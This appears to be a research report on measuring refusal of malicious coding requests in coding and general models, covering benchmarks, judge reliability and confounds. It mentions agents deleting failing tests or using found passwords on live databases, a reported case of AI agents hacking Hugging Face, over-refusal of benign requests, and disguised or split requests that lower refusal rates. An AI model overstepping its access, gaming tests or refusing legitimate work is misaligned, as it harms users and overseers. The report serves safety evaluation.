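# Comparing the safety of open-weight coding models and general instruction-tuned models across vendors

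## What coding models are and which behaviours count as safe

A coding model is a language model that its vendor has trained further on source code and offers for programming tasks such as completing a half-written function, finding a bug or translating a script from one programming language to another. A general instruction-tuned model, or general model for short, takes requests of every kind, including programming. Vendors release many models of both kinds with open weights, which means they publish the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and store what the model has learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the weights are published, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the vendor can no longer monitor its use or recall it.

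To compare the safety of a coding model and a general one, a tester can give both the same harmful requests and count the refusals. The count doesn't show why one model refuses more than the other, because the two usually differ in maker, size and refusal training, as well as in how much code they were trained on. Refusing is also only one of the things people mean by "safe".

### How vendors make a coding model

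Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text containing trillions of tokens. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. It might respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, and it does not reliably refuse any kind of request. To make a coding model, a vendor then continues this training on data that is mostly source code. Next, instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers until it behaves like an assistant. Safety training adds examples and feedback that teach it to refuse harmful requests. These last two stages often run together, since one dataset can contain both kinds of example.

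Meta's older Llama 2 family shows how training can differ between general and coding models. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, only 80 billion of them code, and made two assistants from that base. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained the general assistant, Llama 2-Chat, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (people compare answers, and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer) and a further stage of safety fine-tuning. For the coding assistant, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, started again from the base weights and trained on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. Counting repeats, that is about 425 billion tokens of code, roughly five times the amount in the base model's pretraining data.

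Llama 2-Chat and Code Llama - Instruct, the assistant version of Code Llama, are therefore sibling models, which Meta built from the same base and then trained differently. Code Llama branches off before any of the chat model's safety training, so Meta had to train it for safety separately. For the final tuning, on about 5 billion tokens, Meta reused the instruction data it had collected for Llama 2, which included helpfulness and safety examples, and added about 14,000 programming questions with machine-written solutions that had passed their tests. According to Rozière and colleagues, this lets Code Llama "inherit" the safety of Llama 2.

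Their own measurements only partly support that. At 34 billion parameters, both models produced almost no toxic text (0.00% of outputs for the coding model, 0.02% for the chat model). On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the coding model gave a truthful and informative answer 47.37% of the time and the chat model 67.20%. Some of that gap predates instruction tuning, since the models scored 34.64% and 43.45% without it. TruthfulQA also rewards general knowledge, so the coding model's lower score may be due more to knowledge displaced by code training than to weak safety data. Longer tuning on the safety examples also tended to make the model worse at coding, which gives vendors of coding models a reason to stop early.

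Alibaba's Qwen team took a different approach with its general family, Qwen2.5. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes pretraining on 18 trillion tokens, followed by training on over a million instruction examples and two rounds of reinforcement learning. The second round uses a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The reward model's training data was labelled using six criteria, including harmlessness.

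Hui, Yang and colleagues (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024) made the coding models by training Qwen2.5 on about 5.5 trillion more tokens. They used single files first and whole repositories later, so that the models could learn how files depend on one another. After trying several mixes of data, they chose 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics. A model trained on this mix averaged 55.0 across coding, mathematics and general tests, compared with 31.3 for one trained on code alone.

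During the next stage, instruction tuning, the sibling Qwen models began to differ in more than code. The team removed most instruction examples that contained no code, because too many of them hurt the model's programming. Refusals of harmful questions typically contain no code either, so a filter like this would probably remove them too, although Hui and colleagues don't discuss the point. They scored the examples on a checklist that covers correctness, difficulty, clarity, comments and usefulness to a beginner, but not harm. In the last round, the model learned to prefer the better of two answers. For code, the better answer was the one that passed automatically generated tests or, for more complex code, the one a language-model judge preferred.

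Hui and colleagues describe no safety-training stage and no test of refusals. Some safety examples may still have been included, since the last round of training also used "common data" whose contents they don't specify. On the published accounts, the two pairs of sibling models offer different comparisons. Llama 2-Chat and Code Llama - Instruct were trained on much the same safety data, though not by the same method, and differ mainly in how much code they were trained on. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder seem to differ in both safety data and amount of code.

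### Why the label is hard to apply now

The Qwen team also trained its general Qwen2.5 models on Qwen2.5-Coder's data, using the coding model's pretraining data in pretraining and its instruction data in instruction tuning. Comparing the two therefore means comparing a model with a good deal of code training to one with much more. Their coding scores are also close. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 handwritten Python tasks, the vendor reported 88.4 for the general 32-billion-parameter model and 92.7 for the coding model of the same size, in two separate papers.

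The label has become even harder to apply in 2026. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) used five current models as an automated panel to sort prompts. It classes Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next as specialised in code and the other four (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Super) as general-purpose. Elsewhere, however, the paper counts two coding specialists on the same panel, perhaps a leftover from an earlier line-up. In 2024 DeepSeek still had a separate Coder series, which Hui and colleagues used as a main comparison for their own.

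General models now compete on programming as well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, another Chinese vendor, promotes its most powerful open-weight model, Kimi K3, partly on the claim that it beats leading closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch. People used to choose coding models for this kind of multi-step work. The word "Coder" in a model's name still indicates the vendor's intended use, but it is a poor guide to how much code the model was trained on and doesn't indicate anything about its safety training. A study that sorts models by name alone therefore relies on an unreliable classification.

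### Three behaviours that people call safe

A safe coding model declines harmful requests, such as one for a program that secretly records everything the user's wife types and mails it to him. Testers measure this by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Young and Moody add that testers need to count requests for working malicious software (CODE) separately from requests for an explanation of a harmful technique (KNOWLEDGE). The opposite fault is over-refusal, declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Meta's testers found a little of it in Code Llama. The model could refuse to answer "Can you tell me how to kill a process?", although killing a process just means stopping a program. Rephrasing the question as "How do I kill a process?" avoided the problem.

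The second behaviour is writing secure code in response to harmless requests. If a shop owner asks for a page where customers can log in, the model should write it, and the code should keep strangers out of the customers' accounts rather than, say, store every password in readable form. The usual measure is the secure-and-functional rate, the share of tasks for which the code both works and has no detected vulnerability. Models can also respond to harmless requests by putting the addresses of scam websites in their code. Scam2Prompt, one of the prompt sets that Young and Moody collected, contains 1,377 ordinary-looking developer requests designed to elicit this behaviour.

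The third behaviour appears only when a model acts as an agent, meaning that the software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, files and repeated turns. If a developer asks an agent to fix one failing test, a safe agent fixes the fault and stops there, while an unsafe one might delete the test, or find a password in a settings file and use it to change the live customer database. Such actions are unsafe even if the request was fine and every line of code is flawless. Only 160 of the 6,675 prompts in Young and Moody's collection cover this setting, all from a set called RedCode. In a far more serious case in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models.

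A model can do well on one of these behaviours and badly on another. One that refuses every malicious request can still write the insecure login page, because the shop owner's request isn't malicious. Skill at writing secure code also doesn't prevent a model from writing a keylogger when asked. This is unsurprising, because refusals come mostly from safety examples, whereas secure code depends on the code in the training data and on what the model's developers rewarded. A test that checks whether customers can log in will pass a page that stores their passwords in plain text. Neither kind of training does much to teach an agent when to stop and ask.

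Results can also differ within a single behaviour. Meta ran three exercises in which 25 employees, including specialists in malware and offensive security, tried to get harmful output from Code Llama. The model refused to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, but it wrote a script that encrypts every file in the user's home directory. Rozière and colleagues call requests like the second "dual intent prompts". They don't treat the model's compliance as a clear failure, because people have good reasons to encrypt their own files.

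### Four axes and the problem of confounds

This report compares models by provider, size, architecture and specialisation, any of which could cause differences in these behaviours. The provider decides what safety data a model gets and how much weight to give it. Size is the number of parameters. Architecture is the model's internal design. The main contrast today is between dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many specialised blocks. Specialisation is further training on code.

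These factors are hard to separate because they rarely vary one at a time. Suppose a tester finds that one vendor's 7-billion-parameter coding model helps with malware more often than another vendor's 70-billion-parameter general model. The cause might be the code training, the first vendor's more limited safety data, or the tenfold difference in size. In a study of code training, at least the last two are confounds, meaning factors that vary together with the one under study and could themselves explain the result.

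Even within one vendor's range, models can differ in more than size. Code Llama comes in four sizes, but Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version months after the others and on twice as many tokens. Meta also built that version's assistant from a variant specialised in Python, while the smaller assistants came from the ordinary Code Llama. The 34-billion-parameter model was the only other size not trained to fill gaps in the middle of a file. If the largest assistant refused requests more or less often than the rest, size would be only one of several possible explanations.

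Comparing architectures within Qwen2.5 raises a similar problem. All the open-weight models are dense, and the two mixture-of-experts models are available only as a hosted service. Companies commonly put filters around hosted models to block harmful requests and answers, so a tester might attribute refusals to the architecture when a filter produced them.

### Should coding models refuse more than general ones?

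Young and Moody argue that coding models and the agents built on them should meet a stricter standard for refusal than chat assistants, because a single lapse does more damage. When a general model answers a harmful question, somebody still has to turn the text into an attack, whereas a coding model that complies with the same intent can return a program that runs as written. They add that researchers cannot yet tell whether coding models meet this standard, because existing tests mix requests for text with requests for code.

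The argument against refusing such help is that some people need it for honest work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's investigators tried to analyze the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The guardrails misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, CBS News reports, so the investigators used open-weight models instead. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied days later that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. His reply concerns open release more than refusals, and it does not address the problem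 the investigators faced.

In 2023, some of Meta's testers doubted that malicious code from a language model added much risk, because such code was already easy to find online and writing it was rarely what limited attackers. They said they were judging the models of that year. Their objection is weaker now, because an agent that can break into a company's servers gives an attacker much more than source code.

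The two sides disagree about how strongly a model should suspect harm before it refuses. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking means harm, *H* the damage if the model helps such a person, and *B* the benefit of helping an honest one. Refusing is the better policy when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). Young and Moody argue that code that runs raises *H*, which lowers the threshold, so the model should refuse on weaker suspicion. But code that runs is also more useful to an engineer or an investigator than a description of it, so *B* rises too, and if *B* and *H* both double, the threshold stays the same.

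The stricter standard therefore also assumes that working code helps attackers more than it helps everyone else. This is easy to accept for ransomware, because hardly anyone has an honest use for it and *B* is close to zero. It is doubtful for the script that encrypts a home directory. For much of security work, nobody knows whether it holds. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as so closely intertwined that it remains an open question whether developers can limit one by filtering training data without losing the other. With open weights, the standard also constrains only users who leave the model unmodified, because users can remove the safeguards.

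The argument also applies better to requests than to models. A general model that complies with a request for a keylogger produces a keylogger too, and by 2024 Alibaba's general model scored within a few points of its coding model on HumanEval. If working code calls for extra caution, that caution should apply to any model that can write it, whether or not the vendor calls it a coding model.

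## How refusal of malicious coding requests is measured

To work out a model's refusal rate, a tester needs a set of prompts, the model's responses and a judge's label for each response. Choices about any of the three can shift the result by tens of percentage points.

### From prompt to percentage

A tester sends the model a request, such as the earlier one for a program that records a wife's typing and mails it to her husband, along with a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can draw a refusal one time and a program the next. Testers therefore turn the randomness off or ask more than once. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put each of 141 biology requests to 19 models five times, always with the same two-sentence system prompt.

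The model might respond "I can't help with that", write the whole program, write it without the part that sends the mail, lecture the user about consent before writing it, produce code that crashes, or return nothing. A judge then labels the response as a refusal or compliance. The judge can be a person, a script that searches for phrases such as "I can't", or another language model.

A model that declines 64 of 160 requests has a refusal rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 48%. Asking each question five times doesn't narrow that interval much, because five answers to one prompt are weak evidence of how the model would treat other prompts. RefusalBench includes a control set of 15 plainly dangerous requests, and seven models each refused in all 75 trials. Weidener and colleagues put the lower end of the confidence interval for these models' refusal rate at 95.1%,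 which assumes the 75 trials are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, there are only 15 independent trials, and the lower end drops to about 80%.

### Thirteen collections of prompts

Many studies of coding models take their prompts from public collections. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections that appeared between July 2023 and October 2025 and range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The largest, CySecBench, is that large because language models wrote its prompts, whereas people wrote the 520 in AdvBench by hand. The table lists seven of the thirteen, chosen to show how much they vary.

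| Collection | Size | What the model receives | How the result is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 prompts | Short, direct requests, about a quarter of them for code | Labels by the authors alone |
| RedCode | 4,050 test cases and 160 prompts | Risky tasks for an agent | Scripts check what the code did in a sandbox |
| MalwareBench | 3,520 prompts | 320 requests, each disguised in eleven ways | A language-model judge |
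| CIRCLE | 1,260 prompts | Requests to run code that exhausts processor, memory or disk | Records of what ran |
| MOCHA | 1,821 single requests and 3,601 conversations, plus disguised variants | Requests for malware, sometimes split into harmless-looking steps | An automated classifier |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,559 prompts | Ordinary-looking developer requests | Lists of known malicious web addresses |
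| JAWS-Bench | 464 prompts and codebases | Requests and half-written malicious projects for an agent | Four automated checks, ending with whether the code runs |

Refusal rates depend heavily on the form of the request. In the original test of RMCBench, another of the thirteen collections, eleven models refused 40.36% of requests that described the malware in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to complete or translate. Results on MalwareBench and MOCHA show that models also refuse less often when a request is disguised or split up. Yet ten of the thirteen collections contain only single messages, and only MOCHA spreads a request over a conversation.

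The collections also cover different subjects. CySecBench sorts its prompts into ten types of attack and MOCHA into thirteen families of malware, while several others have no formal categories. Most of the collections include spyware, ransomware and phishing, but only two include software supply-chain attacks. Young and Moody conclude that a model that refuses 80% of the prompts in both MalwareBench and CySecBench is not necessarily refusing the same kinds of request in each.

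Young and Moody also found that none of the thirteen teams reports a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. This statistic measures how far several judges agree beyond what chance would produce. The omission matters more when a person or a language model has to read and judge the response, because readers need to know whether another judge would have decided the same way. It matters less when a script checks whether a file disappeared or whether a web address is on a list of known scams, since there are no judges to disagree, although the check itself can still be wrong. Young and Moody recommend using panels of several judges and publishing a kappa. They disclose an interest in this recommendation because they did both for their own prompt collections.

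### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Many collections mix CODE prompts (for malicious programs) with KNOWLEDGE prompts (for explanations). Let *K* be a model's refusal rate on KNOWLEDGE prompts, *C* its rate on CODE prompts, and *w* the share of KNOWLEDGE prompts in the set. The overall rate is then

*R* = *wK* + (1 − *w*)*C*.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of KNOWLEDGE prompts and 40% of CODE prompts. It scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84% on a set that is 80% KNOWLEDGE and 20% CODE, but 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51% on a set with those shares reversed. A competitor that refuses 70% of both kinds scores 70% on either set, so it looks less safe than the first model on the first set and safer on the second.

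Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five language models sort 3,133 prompts from AdvBench, RMCBench, MalwareBench and CySecBench into two categories. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each read a definition of the categories and eight examples, then answered with a single word. Each prompt received the label chosen by at least three of the five models. Agreement among the models, measured by kappa, was 0.876.

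In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody repeated the labelling on 6,675 prompts from eight collections, this time with the panel of open-weight models described in the previous section. Kappa was 0.767. The panel labelled 4,748 prompts CODE and 1,923 KNOWLEDGE, and left four unresolved. One of the four is a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities, which could mean a program or a design.

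By these labels, real collections differ about as much as the two in the worked example. Roughly three-quarters of AdvBench requests are KNOWLEDGE, while all RMCBench requests are CODE. A model that refuses 95% of KNOWLEDGE requests and 40% of CODE requests would refuse about 82% of AdvBench and 40% of RMCBench.

The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both sorted. Young and Moody treat this as their main evidence that the distinction is real, because they say the panels had no judge in common. But their own lists show Qwen3-Coder-Next on both panels, and one panel's GLM-5.1 is a newer version of the other's GLM-5. The two papers also report different numbers of prompts left undecided by the commercial panel, 98 in one and none in the other. Still, one shared vote in five can't account for agreement this high, and the conclusion holds in a slightly weaker form.

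The judges who assigned the CODE label decided only whether a prompt asks for code, not whether the code would be malicious. About a fifth of the CODE prompts (971) come from Scam2Prompt, whose requests never state a harmful purpose. A model that answers one of these with clean code has done what it should, but a tester who counts only refusals will mark it down. Those prompts need Scam2Prompt's own scoring, a method that checks the code for malicious addresses.

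Young and Moody cite a benchmark of their own in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all KNOWLEDGE prompts but fewer CODE prompts. The gap between each model's two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. This range is provisional because they described the benchmark as unpublished in May 2026.

Even if the range holds up, the request for code may not cause the gap. The KNOWLEDGE prompts that Young and Moody set aside for the benchmark all come from AdvBench, which covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware. Researchers have reused AdvBench since 2023, so vendors may have trained their models to refuse its topics, or even its exact wording. A cleaner test would request the same technique twice, once as an explanation and once as a program. The panel also contained no general models, so the results can't show whether the gap is specific to coding models.

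### How kappa works and when it misleads

Kappa compares the agreement that judges reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, the average share of judge pairs that gave a prompt the same label. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judges assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and higher ones as "almost perfect".

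Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every prompt belongs in one category. Suppose two judges each label one prompt out of 100 KNOWLEDGE and the other 99 CODE, but they choose different prompts for KNOWLEDGE. They agree on 98 prompts, so *P*ₒ is 0.98. Because each judge chooses CODE 99% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01, which is slightly worse than chance.

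Kappa can be low even when judges mostly agree, if nearly all their votes fall into one category. This happened with four of the eight collections in *Code as a Weapon*. Of RedCode's 160 prompts, all five judges labeled 100 as CODE, and four of the five labeled each of the other 60 as CODE. Average pairwise agreement was 0.85, but because 92.5% of all votes were for CODE, chance agreement was 0.861 and kappa was −0.081. Young and Moody suggest that when more than 95% of a collection falls into one category, researchers should report plain agreement alongside kappa or instead of it. The same advice applies to refusal labels when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing.

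Kappa also depends on who sits on the panel, so values from different studies are not readily comparable. Young and Moody attribute the fall from 0.876 to 0.767 mainly to harder prompts, but the new judges must account for some of it, because kappa also fell on collections that both panels had sorted, from 0.775 to 0.664 on CySecBench and from 0.942 to 0.910 on AdvBench. One new judge, Nemotron-3-Super, disagreed with the rest far more often, and without it the overall figure rises to 0.832. The share of unanimous prompts rose from 69.3% to 76.9% even as kappa fell. The commercial judges had failed to return a label more often, which rules out unanimity on a prompt, while kappa covers only the prompts that all five judges labelled.

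### Whether the judge reads responses correctly

Both kappas measure how consistently judges sort requests, which is a separate task from deciding whether a response is a refusal. Consistent judges can still share a mistake, so checking their accuracy requires comparing their labels with those of people who know the subject. Young and Moody have not yet done this for their CODE and KNOWLEDGE labels.

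According to Young and Moody, the MalwareBench team tested three language models as judges by comparing their ratings with those of three experts on 300 responses. GPT-4o matched the experts about 80.3% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B about 69.3% and GPT-4o-mini about 67.3%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 89.7% when the only question was whether a response fell in the lower or upper half of a four-level scale of how fully it delivered the malicious code. Newer models may well do better than these judges from 2024, but the spread among these three shows how much can depend on which model a tester picks.

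A model judge that disagrees with people isn't always wrong, because people also disagree with one another. In a study by Movva and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of conversation safety had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference labels, compared with only 0.51 for the median human annotator. Young and Moody cite GPT-4's figure in their review as a warning against relying on model judges. Their paper on the 3,133 prompts also gives the human figure.

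Some simple algebra shows what judge error does to a comparison. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of compliant responses that it mistakes for refusals. The measured rate is

*m* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*).

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, true rates of 95% and 40% come out as 86% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 55 points to 44, but the order stays the same. As long as the judge has the same error rates for every model and does better than chance, its errors make real differences look smaller but don't create false ones.

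A judge can create false differences in refusal rates between models if its errors vary with a model's style. For example, a general model might surround its code with warnings while a coding model returns only the code. Suppose the judge mistakes 20% of the general model's compliant responses for refusals but only 5% of the coding model's, and recognises every real refusal. If both models refuse 40% of requests, their measured refusal rates will be 52% for the general model and 43% for the coding model. To tell whether a difference of that size is real, readers need the judge's error rate for each type of model, which a single overall figure like MalwareBench's doesn't provide.

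In RefusalBench, three language models judged most of the responses, and all three chose different labels for only 257 of 12,684. Because these disagreements affected only 2% of responses, they can't have changed the overall refusal rates much. Weidener and colleagues argue that they don't affect the refusal rate because the final label was a kind of refusal or non-response in 256 of the 257 cases. But the scoring rules nearly guarantee that result, which weakens their argument. Only two of the five labels describe a model that helped, so three different labels must include at least one of the others, and the rule for ties picks the most restrictive label.

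### Responses that help in part

A model can partly comply with a malicious request, for example by writing a keylogger but leaving out the code that emails the log. Weidener and colleagues therefore sorted responses into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance (the model does the task but omits something substantial and adds caveats), indirect refusal (it deflects or answers a different question), direct refusal, and no usable response.

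A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on which responses count as refusals. On RefusalBench's riskiest research requests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused directly 6.4% of the time, refused indirectly 10.6%, partially complied 64.3%, and gave no usable response 2.6%. The methods section defines the headline refusal rate as direct refusals plus unusable responses, which gives 9.0%, but the results tables add direct and indirect refusals, which gives 17.0%. Counting partial compliance as well would raise the figure to 81.3%. The models rank in almost the same order under the strict definition as under one that includes partial compliance, so the definition affects individual models' rates more than the overall ranking.

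Testers can run the code a model writes instead of judging only the wording of its response. Young and Moody report that when the JAWS-Bench team gave agents malicious requests in an empty workspace, the agents accepted 61% of them on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. Such a gap could distort a comparison between coding models and general ones. A weak model that writes broken malware has the same refusal rate as a strong one that writes working malware if both agree to every request. Only a count of working programs would show that the strong model is more dangerous.

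### Over-refusal and Youden's J

A model that refused every request would score 100% on a collection of purely malicious requests, so a test also needs legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, one of the collections in the review, measures how often models refuse harmless security questions, and JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 kinds of misuse with a harmless counterpart.

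RefusalBench has the same design with three levels of risk. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. The task stays the same within each set, while the target changes from an ordinary human protein (benign) to one from a dangerous germ (borderline) and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). Weidener and colleagues score each model with Youden's *J*, a measure of how well a test separates two groups:

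*J* = true positive rate − false positive rate.

Here the true positive rate is the share of dual-use requests that the model refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses. *J* is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

The results below are for six of the models as of May 2026. The last column shows results for the 15 plainly dangerous prompts from the control set instead of the dual-use prompts.

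| Model | Refused overall | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | *J* | *J* with control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
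| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses more than any other model in the test, but it refuses requests about routine drug targets almost as often as those about dangerous toxins. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but first by *J*. The overall refusal rate rose by almost 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Nearly all of the new refusals were of benign requests, since Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use one, but the increase would look like progress in a ranking by refusal rate.

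*J* depends on which requests a model ought to refuse, which is debatable here. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might also be a first step towards an antidote. Helping with it lowers a model's score, though many biologists would say the model did the right thing. Replacing these prompts with the plainly dangerous ones raises Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's *J* from 0.132 to 0.922. GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused only 10.7% of the plainly dangerous requests. Kimi K2.6 stays near zero and Grok 4.20 has the highest *J* with either set of prompts, so the case against ranking models by refusal rate holds whichever set is used.

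*J* also weights both kinds of error equally. A tester who thinks helping one attacker is worse than turning away ten researchers should weight the two rates accordingly or report them separately.

RefusalBench tests protein design, so its scores can't rank models on malicious coding. Only five of its 47 sets ask for scripts, for jobs such as processing biological data. Asking for code also affected vendors' models differently. At the borderline level, Anthropic's four models refused 35.0% of scripting requests but every request of the other seven kinds. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting requests and 57% of those about predicting a protein's structure, over all three levels of risk.

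## Separating the effects of provider, size, architecture and specialisation

Vendors release only a few models each, so surveys rarely include enough from any one vendor to separate the effects of provider, size, architecture and specialisation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from nine organisations. Six models came from OpenAI, two or three from each of five other organisations, and one from each of the remaining three. When a survey includes only one model from a vendor, readers cannot separate the vendor's influence from the effects of the model's size, age or design.

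### How a 10-point difference becomes a 34-point gap

Comparing coding models with general ones can be misleading if the comparison ignores vendor. In an invented example, vendor A trains its models to refuse readily and vendor B doesn't. At both vendors, coding models refuse 10 percentage points less often than general ones. Because A makes mostly general models and B makes mostly coding models, pooling all the models would show a gap larger than 10 points, since it would include part of the difference between vendors.

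| | General models | Coding models |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 4 models, each refusing 80% | 1 model, refusing 70% |
| Vendor B | 1 model, refusing 40% | 4 models, each refusing 30% |
| Pooled rate | 72% | 38% |

Each pooled rate is an average over five models, which gives (4 × 80 + 40) / 5 = 72% for general models and (70 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 38% for coding models. Grouping models by specialisation alone would therefore show a gap of 34 points, but switching from a general model to a coding model from the same vendor would lower the rate by only 10 points.

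The other 24 points come from the mix of vendors. A supplies 80% of the general models but only 20% of the coding models, and its models refuse 40 points more often than B's, which adds 0.6 × 40 = 24 points to the gap. If A's two shares were swapped, the vendor mix would subtract 24 points instead. The pooled refusal rates would then be 48% for general models and 62% for coding models, so coding models would look safer even though each vendor's coding models refuse less often than its general models.

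Testing more prompts would reduce the margin of error on the 34-point gap, which is already only about 4 points with 200 prompts per model, but it would not separate the effect of specialisation from that of vendor. Comparing models within each vendor and averaging the differences does separate them here, but only because both vendors make both kinds of model and, within each vendor, the two kinds differ only in specialisation.

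### Release date and general capability

Release date can also distort a comparison, even within one vendor. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. A language model judged whether each response violated medical ethics. Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61 across all the models and −0.46 among the open-weight ones. A correlation of −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower violation rate than every older one.

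Vendors such as DeepSeek have been merging their coding models into their general ranges, so a survey can easily end up comparing older coding models with newer general ones. The general models might refuse more because they are newer, even if code training had no effect.

Newer models aren't always safer, though. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a safety score of 0.78 and the later Llama 3.3 70B only 0.39. Both models come from Meta and have the same number of parameters. Each score comes from a single run on 44 tasks, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise alone. Release date is a proxy for whatever vendors changed between releases, and not all of those changes make models refuse more.

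The other variable is general capability, meaning how much a model knows and how well it reasons. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned that vendors could present gains in capability as progress in safety. They collected chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation, and they correlated it with the models' rankings on each safety benchmark.

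About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation for TruthfulQA was 0.81, which supports the suspicion that Code Llama's low score on that test was due more to lost knowledge than to weak safety training. But on three tests of whether models resist disguised harmful requests, the correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so the more capable models resisted somewhat less well. Those three tests are the closest of the set to a refusal rate, though the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

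Later results also suggest that capability is a poor guide to refusal. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two exam-style benchmarks and compared it with how well models resisted disguised harmful requests. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 after they expanded the set to 41. Within single organisations, the correlation averaged 0.26 for this measure and −0.14 for a second one, which tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Organisations still differed after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. By the study's effect sizes, these differences accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on the blackmail measure and over half on the disguised requests. These estimates are based on seven organisations with a few models each, and the exam-style benchmarks may not measure the skills that agents need.

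How capability affects a safety score also depends on the scoring method. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models Wang and colleagues tested fully, got the highest safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that testers may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. Capability is therefore a bigger confound when testers run the malicious code than when they only count refusals.

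Whether a study of coding models should adjust for capability depends on what it is trying to measure. Release date is a straightforward confound because code training can't change when a model came out, but code training can change how capable a model is. If it makes a model better at programming, and more skilled models refuse less, then comparing only equally capable models hides part of the effect of code training. A vendor that wants to know how code training changes refusals overall should therefore not adjust for capability, while a researcher who wants to know whether code training has an effect apart from skill should. It would be sensible to report both results.

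### A regression for refusal

Researchers can estimate several effects together with a mixed-effects logistic regression. Let *p* be the chance that a particular model refuses a particular prompt. The regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of refusal:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · code + *β*₂ · log₁₀(size) + *β*₃ · architecture + *β*₄ · date + *u*(vendor) + *v*(family) + *w*(model) + *q*(prompt).

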